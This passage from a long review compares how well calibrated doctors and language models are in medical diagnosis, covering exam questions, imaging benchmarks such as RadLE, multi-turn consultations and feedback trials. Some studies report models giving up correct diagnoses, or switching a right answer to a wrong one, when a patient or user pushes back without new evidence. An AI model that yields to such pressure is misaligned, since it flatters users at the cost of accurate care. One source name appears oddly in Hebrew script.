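Missing information lowered the model's confidence more than conflicting information did, although the model made more errors when information conflicted. Conflicting findings also weaken the overall evidence, which would lower confidence anyway. After adjustment for the strength of the evidence, missing information lowered confidence by about five points and conflicting findings made almost no difference. The model made only seven errors in total, so the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The effect of missing information on confidence is better supported.

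Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried to create uncertainty by adding warnings to their exam questions. The strongest warning said the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. Average confidence fell by one to two points for four of the five models and by four points for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers conclude that models fail to take in signs of uncertainty.

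The warnings didn't change the questions, which is a good reason for the models' confidence not to change either. GPT-5 answered 83.6% of questions correctly with the strongest warning and 82.8% with none. If the warning had lowered its confidence from 81% to 70%, it would have been almost 14 points underconfident. A better test would remove clinical details from the questions and check whether confidence falls as much as accuracy does.

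In their other experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with a statement that there was not enough information, which produced much larger errors. GPT-5 chose that statement only 19% of the time, half as often as GPT-4o. Its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, which left it overconfident by 50 points. But its confidence was a better warning of mistakes than GPT-4o's, since only 19% of all its answers were both wrong and more than 80% confident, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

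This test is harsh because the question still contained all the clinical details, so a model that could identify the right answer might reasonably have rejected the claim that information was lacking. "None of the above" would have been more accurate. The experiment shows that GPT-5 can be badly overconfident when a question is faulty, which is different from failing to detect that a patient's history is incomplete.

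Models may handle incomplete histories better than this suggests. Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 written cases and doctor-patient conversations in stages, from 1% of the information to 100%, and asked for a new diagnosis at each stage. Accuracy rose fairly steadily. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4.1 for a confidence figure, its average confidence rose almost in step with its accuracy (correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on all three sets of cases). When they asked it to list several possible diagnoses with a confidence figure for each, the correlation fell to 0.27 on one set. As with doctors, a high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence.

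### Medical images

All the models tested in two recent studies of medical images were overconfident. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models on questions about X-rays and other scans, such as which organ an image showed or whether it was abnormal. They measured confidence mainly by how consistent a model's answers were when it was asked the same question 20 times. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 65% and average confidence from 64% to 95%. Each model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy, by 19 to 34 percentage points.

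The models were less well calibrated when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from a fixed set such as "yes" and "no". For stated confidence, the average ECE of the medium-sized models was 0.24 on the fixed-choice questions and 0.42 on the open-ended ones. Multiple-choice exams may therefore make models look better calibrated than they would be in ordinary use, where nobody gives them a list of possible diagnoses.

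In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) tested three low- or mid-priced models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, on 318 sets of photographs that people had taken of their own skin. Each model suggested up to three conditions and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. When Gemini gave a condition the highest rating, at least one of three dermatologists had also listed it 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini.

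The dermatologists worked only from the photographs and often disagreed with each other, so these percentages measure agreement, not proven accuracy. Treating a rating of 5 as 100% is also questionable. Each model's confidence in its first choice averaged between 4.1 and 4.2, hardly varied from case to case, and was almost unrelated to the dermatologists' confidence (correlations of 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude). This result is more worrying, and it doesn't depend on converting ratings to percentages. A clinic that asked a dermatologist to check only the cases where the model was unsure would miss many of the difficult ones.

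How well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones can also depend on the type of question. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested two small models on medical images and found that their stated confidence didn't separate the two when a question required several steps of clinical reasoning.

The image questions were harder for the models than most of the exam questions, so the hard-easy effect may explain part of the difference in overconfidence. These results therefore don't prove that images themselves make models overconfident. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same cases as images and as written descriptions, and adjusting for any difference in accuracy.

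### Does a larger model help?

Byun and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of the same models, ranging from 2 billion to 38 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). Calibration improved with size in eight of 15 comparisons and got worse in seven. The largest version of Qwen3-VL, for example, was nine points more accurate than the smallest but also nine points more confident, so both were overconfident by 30 points.

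Omar's exam results are quite different. Llama 3 was overconfident by 32 points with 8 billion parameters and underconfident by 6 with 70 billion. Qwen2 was overconfident by 30 points with 7 billion parameters and had almost no gap between confidence and accuracy with 72 billion. The larger version of each model was more accurate and less confident than the smaller one.

The larger versions' confidence was only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3 70B was six points more confident when right than when wrong, and Qwen2 72B only two points, while the small versions of both were slightly more confident when wrong. The two studies used different models, questions and measures of confidence, so they can't show why the larger models were better calibrated in one but not the other. Their results still mean that a buyer can't assume a larger model will be better calibrated.

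More advanced models don't always have better discrimination either. On the memory vignettes, AUROC was 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.87 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.79 for GPT-4.1 mini, although GPT-4.1 mini was the most accurate of the three. It made only four mistakes, so its AUROC is very uncertain.

### Consultations over several turns

An exam question supplies all the relevant facts at once, but in a consultation the model has to decide what to ask and when to stop. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) turned exam cases into conversations and found that the accuracy of 15 models fell sharply, partly because they often stopped asking questions too early.

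Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also recorded the models' confidence. They built about a thousand interactive cases from published case reports. In each case, a model questioned and examined a simulated patient and gave a provisional diagnosis, then ordered tests and gave a final one. Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model's top choice exactly matched the correct diagnosis.

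| Model | Accuracy, provisional | Accuracy, final | Confidence, provisional | Confidence, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 45% | 77% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 38% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 33% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 49% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 29% | 47% |
| Grok 3 mini | 10% | 16% | 30% | 36% |

Ordering tests made every model more accurate, but in five of the six it raised confidence more than accuracy. Gemini's accuracy rose by 18 points and its confidence by 32. It got 69% right when given all the information at once, so it seems to have missed many diagnoses because it failed to gather the information it needed.

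Chiu and colleagues nevertheless describe Gemini and o4-mini as well calibrated. Their confidence score gives credit for near misses, such as a closely related disease, and counting these as correct would shrink the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Exact matching is strict, but the correct diagnosis was among Gemini's first five choices only 48% of the time, still far below its average confidence of 77%.

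The models also tended to become more confident in any diagnosis they kept after seeing the test results, whether or not it was correct. Confidence rose by an average of 10 to 12 points for Gemini, o4-mini and DeepSeek. Chiu and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the tendency to treat new information as support for what one already believes. This tendency may explain why confidence followed accuracy more closely in Ren and colleagues' test, where the models made a new diagnosis at every stage and had no earlier one to keep.

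Conversation can make calibration worse even without new clinical facts. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), a study of language models in general, found that a model became more overconfident in its second reply, especially after a persuasive message from the user. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model had changed a correct first answer to a wrong one.

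### Models released in 2026

Some tests of newer models assess how the models express uncertainty but don't measure calibration. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes how the company evaluates models such as GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026. Physicians write criteria for judging answers in realistic health conversations, and OpenAI expects a good answer to explain uncertainty without overstating confidence. An answer can meet that standard with suitably cautious language, even if the model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy over many cases.

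Other results suggest that overconfidence persists in newer models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models, including a version of Claude Fable, on 200 radiology cases. Many of the models gave wrong findings with full confidence.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then the free models from Anthropic and OpenAI, on 1,391 cases. Most of the cases came from a difficult collection of case reports. Each model listed five possible diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. The models rated nearly every first choice 4 or 5, even though their accuracy on the difficult collection was so low that the researchers left it out of their main results. The ratings therefore gave little indication that most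 of the cases were hard, but they aren't percentages, so they can't be used to calculate a calibration gap.

The researchers then had a simulated patient respond three times without adding any medical information. When the patient only asked neutral questions, most models kept nearly all the diagnoses they had rated 5, but GPT-5.6 Luna dropped 19.5% of them. When the patient expressed doubt without suggesting another disease, MedGemma, a model trained on medical material, dropped 27% of these diagnoses and Llama 3.1 8B dropped 93.5%, with the other models in between.

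The ratings were somewhat informative, since every model was more likely to abandon a diagnosis it had rated 4 or lower. But a doctor who was almost certain of a diagnosis would need a better reason than a patient's doubt to give it up. Changing diagnoses also made the models less accurate. When the patient insisted on a wrong but plausible diagnosis, accuracy on licensing exam cases fell by about 12 points for both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and by 32 points for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to versions that reason before answering.

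## How do doctors and models compare on the same cases?

When asked to estimate the probability of a disease from a written case, language models have come closer to the published evidence than clinicians, although both usually guess too high. On difficult X-rays and scans, radiologists have scored better than any model on a test that penalizes confident mistakes. These tests measure different things, and most studies measure the confidence of either doctors or models, not both on the same patients.

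### Clinicians' estimates of disease probability

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary care practitioners (290 residents, 202 fully qualified physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants) in seven US states and Washington, DC. Each practitioner read four short scenarios and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one.

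The first patient was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough, worsening breathlessness and reduced breath sounds on one side, who might have pneumonia. The second was a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or risk factors who was due for a mammogram (a breast X-ray). The third was a 43-year-old woman with unusual chest pain but a normal heart tracing, who might have cardiac ischaemia (a reduced blood supply to the heart muscle). The fourth was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain, who might have a urinary tract infection.

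The table gives the practitioners' median estimates, with the range that the researchers took from published evidence in brackets.

| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
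| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

Every median estimate was too high. Residents, qualified physicians and the other practitioners all overestimated, though their estimates differed somewhat. For example, the median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before the mammogram was 2% for qualified physicians, 5% for residents and 10% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

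These overestimates aren't all overconfidence, as with the pulmonary embolism example in the first section. Before the X-ray, the median practitioner was overconfident about pneumonia by at least 38 points. But a practitioner who puts the chance of breast cancer at 5% before the mammogram is almost five points underconfident that the woman doesn't have it.

Many practitioners would also have acted on their estimates. After a positive stress test, 78% would have treated the woman for ischaemia, although the evidence put her chance of having it at 11% or less. After a negative chest X-ray, 73% would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia. It can be sensible to treat a dangerous infection that is only moderately likely, but these answers suggest that some practitioners used a high number to mean "I would treat this", and one told the researchers that estimating probabilities "isn't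 how you do medicine".

### A question with one right answer

Morgan and colleagues also included a question that needs no medical knowledge. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A test detects everyone who has it (100% sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (95% specificity). How likely is it that someone who tests positive has the disease?

Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(disease if positive) = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

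= (1 × 0.001) ÷ (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.001 ÷ 0.05095, or about 2%.

In a group of 1,000 people, the one who is ill tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 who are healthy. Only one of the roughly 51 positive results is correct.

For a positive result, the residents' median answer was 95%, and at least half of them gave exactly that figure, probably because they read "95% specificity" as "right 95% of the time". For a negative result, their median answer was 5%, but the correct answer is 0% because the test never misses anyone who is ill. Earlier researchers had asked doctors the same question about positive results and got the same answer.

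### Too high a starting point, or too much trust in the test?

A practitioner can overestimate the probability of disease after a test because she started too high or because she read too much into the result. The likelihood ratio, the factor by which a test result should multiply the odds of disease, separates these errors. Odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. In the question above, a positive result is 20 times as common in the ill as in the healthy (100% against 5%), so the ratio is 20. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to 20 to 999, which again gives a probability of about 2%. Anyone who answers 95% has multiplied the odds by about 19,000 instead of 20.

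For pneumonia, the practitioners' main error was their starting estimate. A starting probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. A positive chest X-ray has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, so it should raise those odds to about 10 to 1, or 91%. The median answer was 95%, which is close. The mammogram result is similar. The evidence suggests that a positive mammogram multiplies the odds by 13 to 33, so someone who starts at 5% should end between 41% and 63%. The median answer was 50%.

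That calculation uses group medians, and individuals did worse. When Morgan and colleagues calculated a ratio for each practitioner, the median for a positive mammogram was 44, so many of them did overreact. After a negative mammogram, the typical practitioner did not change their estimate, although the result should have cut the odds by at least three-quarters.

Practitioners greatly overestimated how much a positive stress test should change their estimates. The test's likelihood ratio is only 2.0 to 2.7, so a positive result should raise a 10% estimate to around 20%, but the median practitioner's estimate after the result was 70%.

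### Are the reference ranges right?

The researchers had to decide what the correct answers were, and some of their ranges are more reliable than others. They looked first for recent systematic reviews, then for studies that guidelines often cite. A panel of physicians overseeing the study discussed this evidence and agreed on the final figures. The ranges after testing follow from the ranges before testing by Bayes' rule, so a mistake in the starting range would carry over to the other two.

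The breast cancer range is hard to dispute. If the correct figure were 5%, one in 20 women without symptoms or risk factors would have breast cancer at a routine visit.

The pneumonia range is more open to question. It depends on how much weight to give a fever, a fast pulse and reduced breath sounds when they occur together, and Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that medicine has no standard method for estimating a pretest probability. But the range would have to be badly wrong for the practitioners' estimates to be accurate. Even if the true figure were 60%, their median of 80% would be 20 points too high, and a positive X-ray would justify an estimate of 79%, not their 95%.

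The right answer in the urinary infection case depends partly on how infection is defined. The man had no symptoms that count towards an infection, and doctors now call bacteria in the urine of such a patient asymptomatic bacteriuria rather than an infection. A practitioner who used the older, broader definition could reasonably put the chance of infection at 80% after a positive culture, because the culture shows that bacteria are present. Morgan and colleagues suggest that this change of definition may explain some of the high estimates.

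Practitioners' own patients may also have influenced their answers. Many of those surveyed were residents or academic physicians, who often see sicker people than the average family doctor, so an estimate that is too high for a typical primary care patient may be about right for theirs. Test results also vary in how abnormal they are, and a practitioner who pictured a strongly abnormal mammogram had reason to give a higher figure than one who pictured a faint shadow. These objections don't apply to the arithmetic question, which practitioners got wrong by 93 points.

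### GPT-4 and o1-preview on the same scenarios

In 2023, the internist Adam Rodman and colleagues gave Morgan's questions to GPT-4 and collected 100 answers to each. According to Healio's *Artificial intelligence accurately estimates diagnosis probabilities*, GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians in all five cases, both before testing and after a negative result. After a positive result, it was more accurate in two cases, about as accurate in two, and less accurate in one.

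Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, repeated the test with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. *Science* published a later version of their study in April 2026. The preprint gives these median estimates for the two models, with GPT-4 first:

| Disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
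|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 72%, 70% | 95%, 95% | 25%, 29% |
| Breast cancer | 1.4%, 0.3% | 7.8%, 2.8% | 0.2%, 0.1% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 2.5%, 5% | 69%, 11% | 5%, 2% |
| Urinary tract infection | 26%, 15% | 90%, 90% | 5%, 1% |

Both models did much better than the clinicians on breast cancer. On pneumonia they made almost the same mistake as the clinicians, estimating a probability of about 70% before the X-ray and 95% after a positive one. This agreement is weak evidence that the reference range is too low, because the models learned from text that doctors wrote and could have picked up doctors' habits along with their knowledge.

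Across these 12 estimates, the mean error averaged 31 percentage points for the clinicians, 23 for GPT-4 and 16 for o1-preview. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the two models performed similarly except on the stress test, where o1-preview was much closer to the evidence. They also describe superhuman performance in all their experiments, which is too strong for this one because o1-preview's mean error after a positive urine culture was 78 points, compared with 62 for the clinicians.

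Rodman and colleagues explain that the question about the urine culture described the patient as having a possible urinary infection when he had asymptomatic bacteriuria. Some clinicians noticed this, and at least a quarter of them gave a probability of 30% or less after the positive culture. GPT-4 apparently accepted the description, and three-quarters of its answers were 90% or more.

The comparison is uneven in other ways. The clinicians answered in 2018 and 2019, without reference books or calculators. Morgan and colleagues recruited them through group practices and residency programmes, and half had been in practice for three years or less, although Brodeur and colleagues call them nationally representative. The models may have had an advantage, because the correct ranges had been public since April 2021 and o1-preview's training text ran to October 2023. However, o1-preview's answers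 on pneumonia show no sign that it had memorized the ranges.

### A worse median with a smaller average error

Before the urine culture, GPT-4's median estimate of infection was 26%, and the clinicians' was 20%. The evidence range was 0 to 1%, so the typical clinician was closer to it. Yet Healio reports a mean error of 26.2 points for GPT-4 and 32.2 for the clinicians. (Brodeur and colleagues give 32.4 for the clinicians.)

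The figures are compatible because the clinicians disagreed far more than GPT-4's runs did. The middle half of the clinicians' answers ran from 10% to 50%, and the middle half of GPT-4's from 20% to 30%. Five invented answers from each can reproduce the pattern:

| | Five answers | Median | Mean error from 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% | 20% | 32.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 20%, 24%, 26%, 30%, 33% | 26% | 26.1 points |

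The clinicians were more often nearly right than the models, but also more often wildly wrong. The two clinicians who answered 50% and 80% account for most of their group's error but don't affect its median.

The mean error matters to a patient who sees one clinician chosen at random, because she might get the one who says 80%. A hospital that could pool its clinicians' estimates could use the median instead. In this case the median is slightly better than GPT-4's estimate (20% versus 26%), but the difference hardly matters when the right answer is below 1%.

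### Did the models use the test results better?

The models' errors were smaller mainly because their estimates before the test result were more accurate. The next table gives the factor by which each group raised its estimated odds of disease after a positive result, calculated from the median estimates.

| Positive result | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
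| Mammogram | 13–33 | 19 | 6 | 10 |
| Stress test | 2.0–2.7 | 21 | 86 | 2.3 |
| Urine culture | 9 | 16 | 26 | 51 |

The clinicians were closest to the evidence on three of the four tests, and o1-preview was closest on the stress test. These ratios are rough, particularly when the final estimate is near 100%. If the clinicians had said 91% instead of 95% after the X-ray, their ratio would have been almost exactly right. Still, the ratios give no reason to think that the models were generally better than the clinicians at revising their estimates after a test result.

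In a pneumonia case, GPT-4 made two errors that partly cancelled. Its initial estimate of 72% was too high, and after a negative X-ray it lowered that estimate to 25%, when the result justified a drop only to 46%. The clinicians adjusted their estimate by about the right amount but ended at 50%, much further than GPT-4 from the evidence range of 10 to 19%.

GPT-4's estimates for the stress test are inconsistent. Its median probability of ischaemia was 2.5% before the test, 5% after a negative result and 69% after a positive result. A negative result should have lowered the probability. If either result would raise it, the estimate before the test should have been higher. These are medians of 100 varying answers to each question, so the inconsistency may not have occurred within any single run.

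### Why these scenarios can't measure calibration

Morgan's scenarios show how far an estimate is from a reference value for a few kinds of patient. Measuring calibration would require estimates for many real patients with known outcomes.

The choice of scenarios also favours anyone who gives low estimates. In three of the four, the disease was very unlikely before the test, and even a positive result left its probability below 12%. A respondent who answered 5% to all 12 questions would have had a mean error of about 10 points, compared with 16 for o1-preview. Those answers would be useless in a clinic because they would be the same for every patient.

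Random errors also push estimates upwards when the true probability is close to zero, as they do at the bottom of any confidence scale. This can't explain why the medians were too high, but it exaggerates the clinicians' mean errors because their answers were more scattered. Adding scenarios in which the disease was almost certain would show whether clinicians overestimate the probability of disease in general or give answers that are too far from both ends of the scale. The gastroenterologists, hepatologists and surgeons whom Cucchetti and colleagues tested on general knowledge gave answers that were too far from both ends.

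Good estimates for a typical patient may not carry over to individuals either. In the earlier test on the records of 660 hospital patients, two open models' stated probabilities were no better than chance at separating patients with a disease from those without it. Those models were weaker than o1-preview, but they also had a harder task, since nobody had reduced the records to the few facts that mattered.

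### Better diagnoses without a measure of confidence

Brodeur and colleagues also tested whether o1, the full version of o1-preview, could name the right diagnosis for real patients. They used the records of 79 people admitted to hospital through a Boston emergency department. At three stages, from the nurse's first assessment to admission, the model and two experienced internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the same notes. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and mostly couldn't tell.

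| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Seen by an emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

Each percentage is the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. The model did best at every stage, and its lead was largest when the least information was available. The study included 79 patients, though *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) reports 76 in the published version. With so few patients, the model's four-point lead over the first physician at admission could easily be due to chance.

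A model that names the right diagnosis more often may still estimate probabilities badly, as o1-preview did for pneumonia. The emergency department experiment can't show whether o1 was less confident when its list of diagnoses was wrong, because neither the model nor the physicians had to rate their confidence.

### Confidence on difficult radiology cases

In the RadLE 2.0 test ("Radiology's Last Exam"), both radiologists and models rated their confidence in their diagnoses. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released the test in mid-2026. The Decoder reports that 16 models and a panel of radiologists attempted its 200 cases. They had to give a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and they could answer "I don't know".

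The main score combines accuracy with confidence. A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, which implies 10 points for each correct answer at the highest confidence. The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave more correct diagnoses than any other model but did not lead on this score. In a hypothetical example, one model answers all 200 cases at the highest confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong, so it scores (120 − 80) × 10 = 400. A second model, equally confident when it answers, gets 100 right and 20 wrong and says "I don't know" to the other 80. It scores (100 − 20) × 10 = 800. The second model gives fewer correct diagnoses, but a radiologist working with it would have far fewer confident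 mistakes to catch. According to the CRASH Lab, several of the real models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Open models and those trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

The score measures accuracy as well as calibration. The radiologists scored about 231 points higher than Claude Fable 5. Turning a confident mistake into a confident correct answer raises the score by 20 points, so 12 more correct diagnoses out of 200 could account for the whole difference, even if the radiologists were no better than the model at judging their own answers.

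The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro is more informative because its accuracy was nearly the same as the radiologists', yet its score was at least 231 points lower. A small difference in accuracy could explain some of the gap. The rest must come from the radiologists being less often sure of a wrong answer, more often sure of a right one, or more willing to say they didn't know. This is the best evidence so far that doctors can judge their own answers better than an equally accurate model. But it comes from only one model and one panel, and The Decoder's account doesn't say how many radiologists took part.

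The scoring may also discourage people from reporting their true confidence. Suppose lower ratings carry proportionately smaller rewards and penalties. A radiologist who is 60% sure can expect to gain two points if she claims the highest confidence (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), but only one point if she chooses a rating halfway up the scale. If she is 40% sure, any answer loses points on average, so she should say "I don't know". The best strategy is therefore to claim either complete confidence or none. Under the Brier score, the best strategy is to report one's true confidence. If the radiologists used the middle of the scale honestly, RadLE's scoring would have understated how useful their ratings were.

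### How hard the cases were

In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) describe the first version of the CRASH Lab's benchmark as 50 complex cases, deliberately chosen from the kind that radiologists routinely struggle with. The benchmark measured only accuracy. Specialist radiologists got 83% right and trainees 45%. Gemini 3 Pro got 51% through its web interface, and 59%, 52% and 60% in three further runs with more reasoning. GPT-5, the best of the models tested two months earlier, got 30%.

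If the radiologists in the second version had also got 83% right and always claimed the highest confidence, they would have scored 1,320. They scored 988.7, so they were less accurate on the new cases, less confident, or both. Because of the hard-easy effect, routine X-rays might give smaller errors for both radiologists and models. The ranking may also change, given the pace of improvement in the first version, and the CRASH Lab plans to keep adding models.

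Radiologists also did better in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026), where every model was 9 to 36 percentage points less accurate than the two radiologists it was compared with on the same chest X-rays. The study also calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities they gave to their answers, but its comparison with the radiologists was about accuracy. If a model does not need the image because it can work out the answer from the wording of the question, it may be confident and correct for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient's X-ray.

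### Other comparisons of confidence

Dolphin and Knowles also collected confidence ratings from doctors and models on the same photographs of skin conditions. But the dermatologists' own opinions were the reference standard, so the study couldn't measure how often a confident dermatologist was wrong or show whether the doctors or the models were better calibrated.

Combining separate studies doesn't reliably show whether clinicians or models are better calibrated. The clinicians in the X-ray study that גואטה reported were overconfident on hard images. In *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025), the average confidence of 48 models exceeded their average accuracy, and none had an AUROC above 0.63. But the clinicians were looking at bones while the models were answering questions about the digestive system, and swapping the cases might reverse any ranking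 based on the size of their errors.

### Do written cases and images point the same way?

Neither doctors nor models have done better in every comparison so far. Models came closer than clinicians to the right probabilities in Morgan's written scenarios, and o1 named more correct diagnoses than doctors did from written hospital notes. Radiologists did better than models on images, both in accuracy and in RadLE's combined score. These results fit the view, which Narang also reports, that current models reason less well about images and other non-text material than about text.

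The studies differ in more than the form of the case. The written scenarios required an estimate of the probability of a particular disease, while RadLE measured how confident respondents were in their own diagnosis. Over half of Morgan's practitioners were residents in general fields, estimating risks they rarely have to put into numbers, while the radiologists were doing work they had specialised in. Radiologists might also beat a model at estimating probabilities from written reports in their own field, and general practitioners would probably do badly on RadLE.

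A written test of diagnostic confidence would be easy to add to a study like the one in Boston. The physicians and the model had read the same notes, and other physicians had established the final diagnoses. The researchers would only have needed to ask the model and each physician being tested for the percentage chance that the first diagnosis on their list was right. With 79 patients, the calibration gaps would have had a margin of error of about ten points, which is small enough to detect errors as large as those on the hard X-rays but too large to detect the five-to-nine-point gaps in the headache and dermatology studies.

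## Can miscalibration be corrected?

Researchers can remove most of a language model's overconfidence by comparing its past confidence figures with how often it was right, then adjusting new figures to match. This adjustment doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, though some kinds of training do. Doctors have proved harder to correct. In trials, feedback and reflection sometimes made trainees more accurate, but there is little evidence that either taught them to judge how likely a particular diagnosis was to be right.

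### Feedback on past diagnoses

Kuhn and colleagues randomly divided 69 first-year trainee general practitioners into two groups. Everyone diagnosed 12 written cases and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 9. After each case, the 34 trainees in the feedback group saw the correct diagnosis next to their own, while the other 35 went straight on to the next case.

Accuracy averaged about 42% in both groups. When the researchers converted the confidence ratings to a rough percentage, the trainees were overconfident by 15 points with feedback and 22 points without it, a difference that chance could explain. Feedback seems to have lowered confidence mainly in correct diagnoses, where the average rating was 5.9 with feedback and 6.5 without. For wrong diagnoses the ratings were 5.1 and 5.3. The trainees who got feedback were therefore slightly worse at telling their correct diagnoses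 from their wrong ones. The researchers only added this analysis afterwards, so it needs confirming, but it is plausible, because a trainee who has just seen several of her mistakes knows that she is often wrong without knowing which of the next cases she will get wrong.

An earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues had a better result, with feedback on three cases improving both experts' and students' calibration on three new ones. But those cases were easy, and Kuhn and colleagues suspect that the participants simply learned they were usually right and gave themselves the same high rating on every case.

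Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, tested whether more detailed feedback is better at correcting miscalibration. They randomly assigned 125 Dutch medical students, who were about to start hospital placements, to three groups, and each student diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback, another learned only whether each answer was right, and the third got the correct diagnosis with an explanation. The 116 students who finished then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

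| Feedback | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | +8 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | −1 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 64% | −4 |

Feedback removed the overconfidence, mostly by making the students better at reading X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points and their confidence by only about six. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the students also became better at judging their own answers.

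The study measured calibration with R², which shows how closely confidence followed accuracy, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). R² was 0.05 without feedback, 0.12 with simple feedback and 0.19 with explanations. With about 40 students in each group, chance could easily produce differences of this size. On the difficult X-rays, R² was 0.02 or less in all three groups. The final test came straight after the feedback, so the study can't show whether any benefit lasts.

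### Deliberate reflection

In earlier psychology experiments, people became less overconfident when researchers asked them for reasons against their own answers. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar approach with 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students had 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. For each photograph, 33 students then spent three and a half minutes listing the features that supported their diagnosis, the features that counted against it, and two alternatives. The other 28 looked for medical terms in a crossword. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis and a confidence rating.

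The students who reflected ended up right 49.7% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the others. About half of that difference existed before anyone reflected, possibly because the researchers assigned whole teaching groups in turn instead of randomising individual students. Average confidence was 64% with reflection and 59% without, so the two groups were overconfident by 15 and 20 points, which was not a significant difference. On the six hardest photographs, where a warning would have been most useful, the students who reflected were overconfident by 37 points and the others by 35.

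### What weather forecasters have that doctors lack

Doctors get little feedback in ordinary practice. An emergency doctor usually sees a patient for a few hours, then sends them home or hands them over to a ward. For *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, Butler, Taft and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 emergency clinicians at a US university hospital. Some looked up former patients' records out of curiosity, but otherwise they often heard nothing unless the patient came back.

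The researchers built a prototype that used hospital records to show each clinician what became of their pneumonia diagnoses. Across the department, only 26% of patients admitted with an initial diagnosis of pneumonia still had that diagnosis at discharge. Many of the diagnoses that were later dropped may have been sensible precautions. Clinicians said they often treated patients in case it was pneumonia, and one pointed out that the notes for a supposed error had said "possible pneumonia". The discharge diagnosis can also be wrong. Nobody had recorded a probability, so the records couldn't be used to tell confident mistakes from reasonable precautions.

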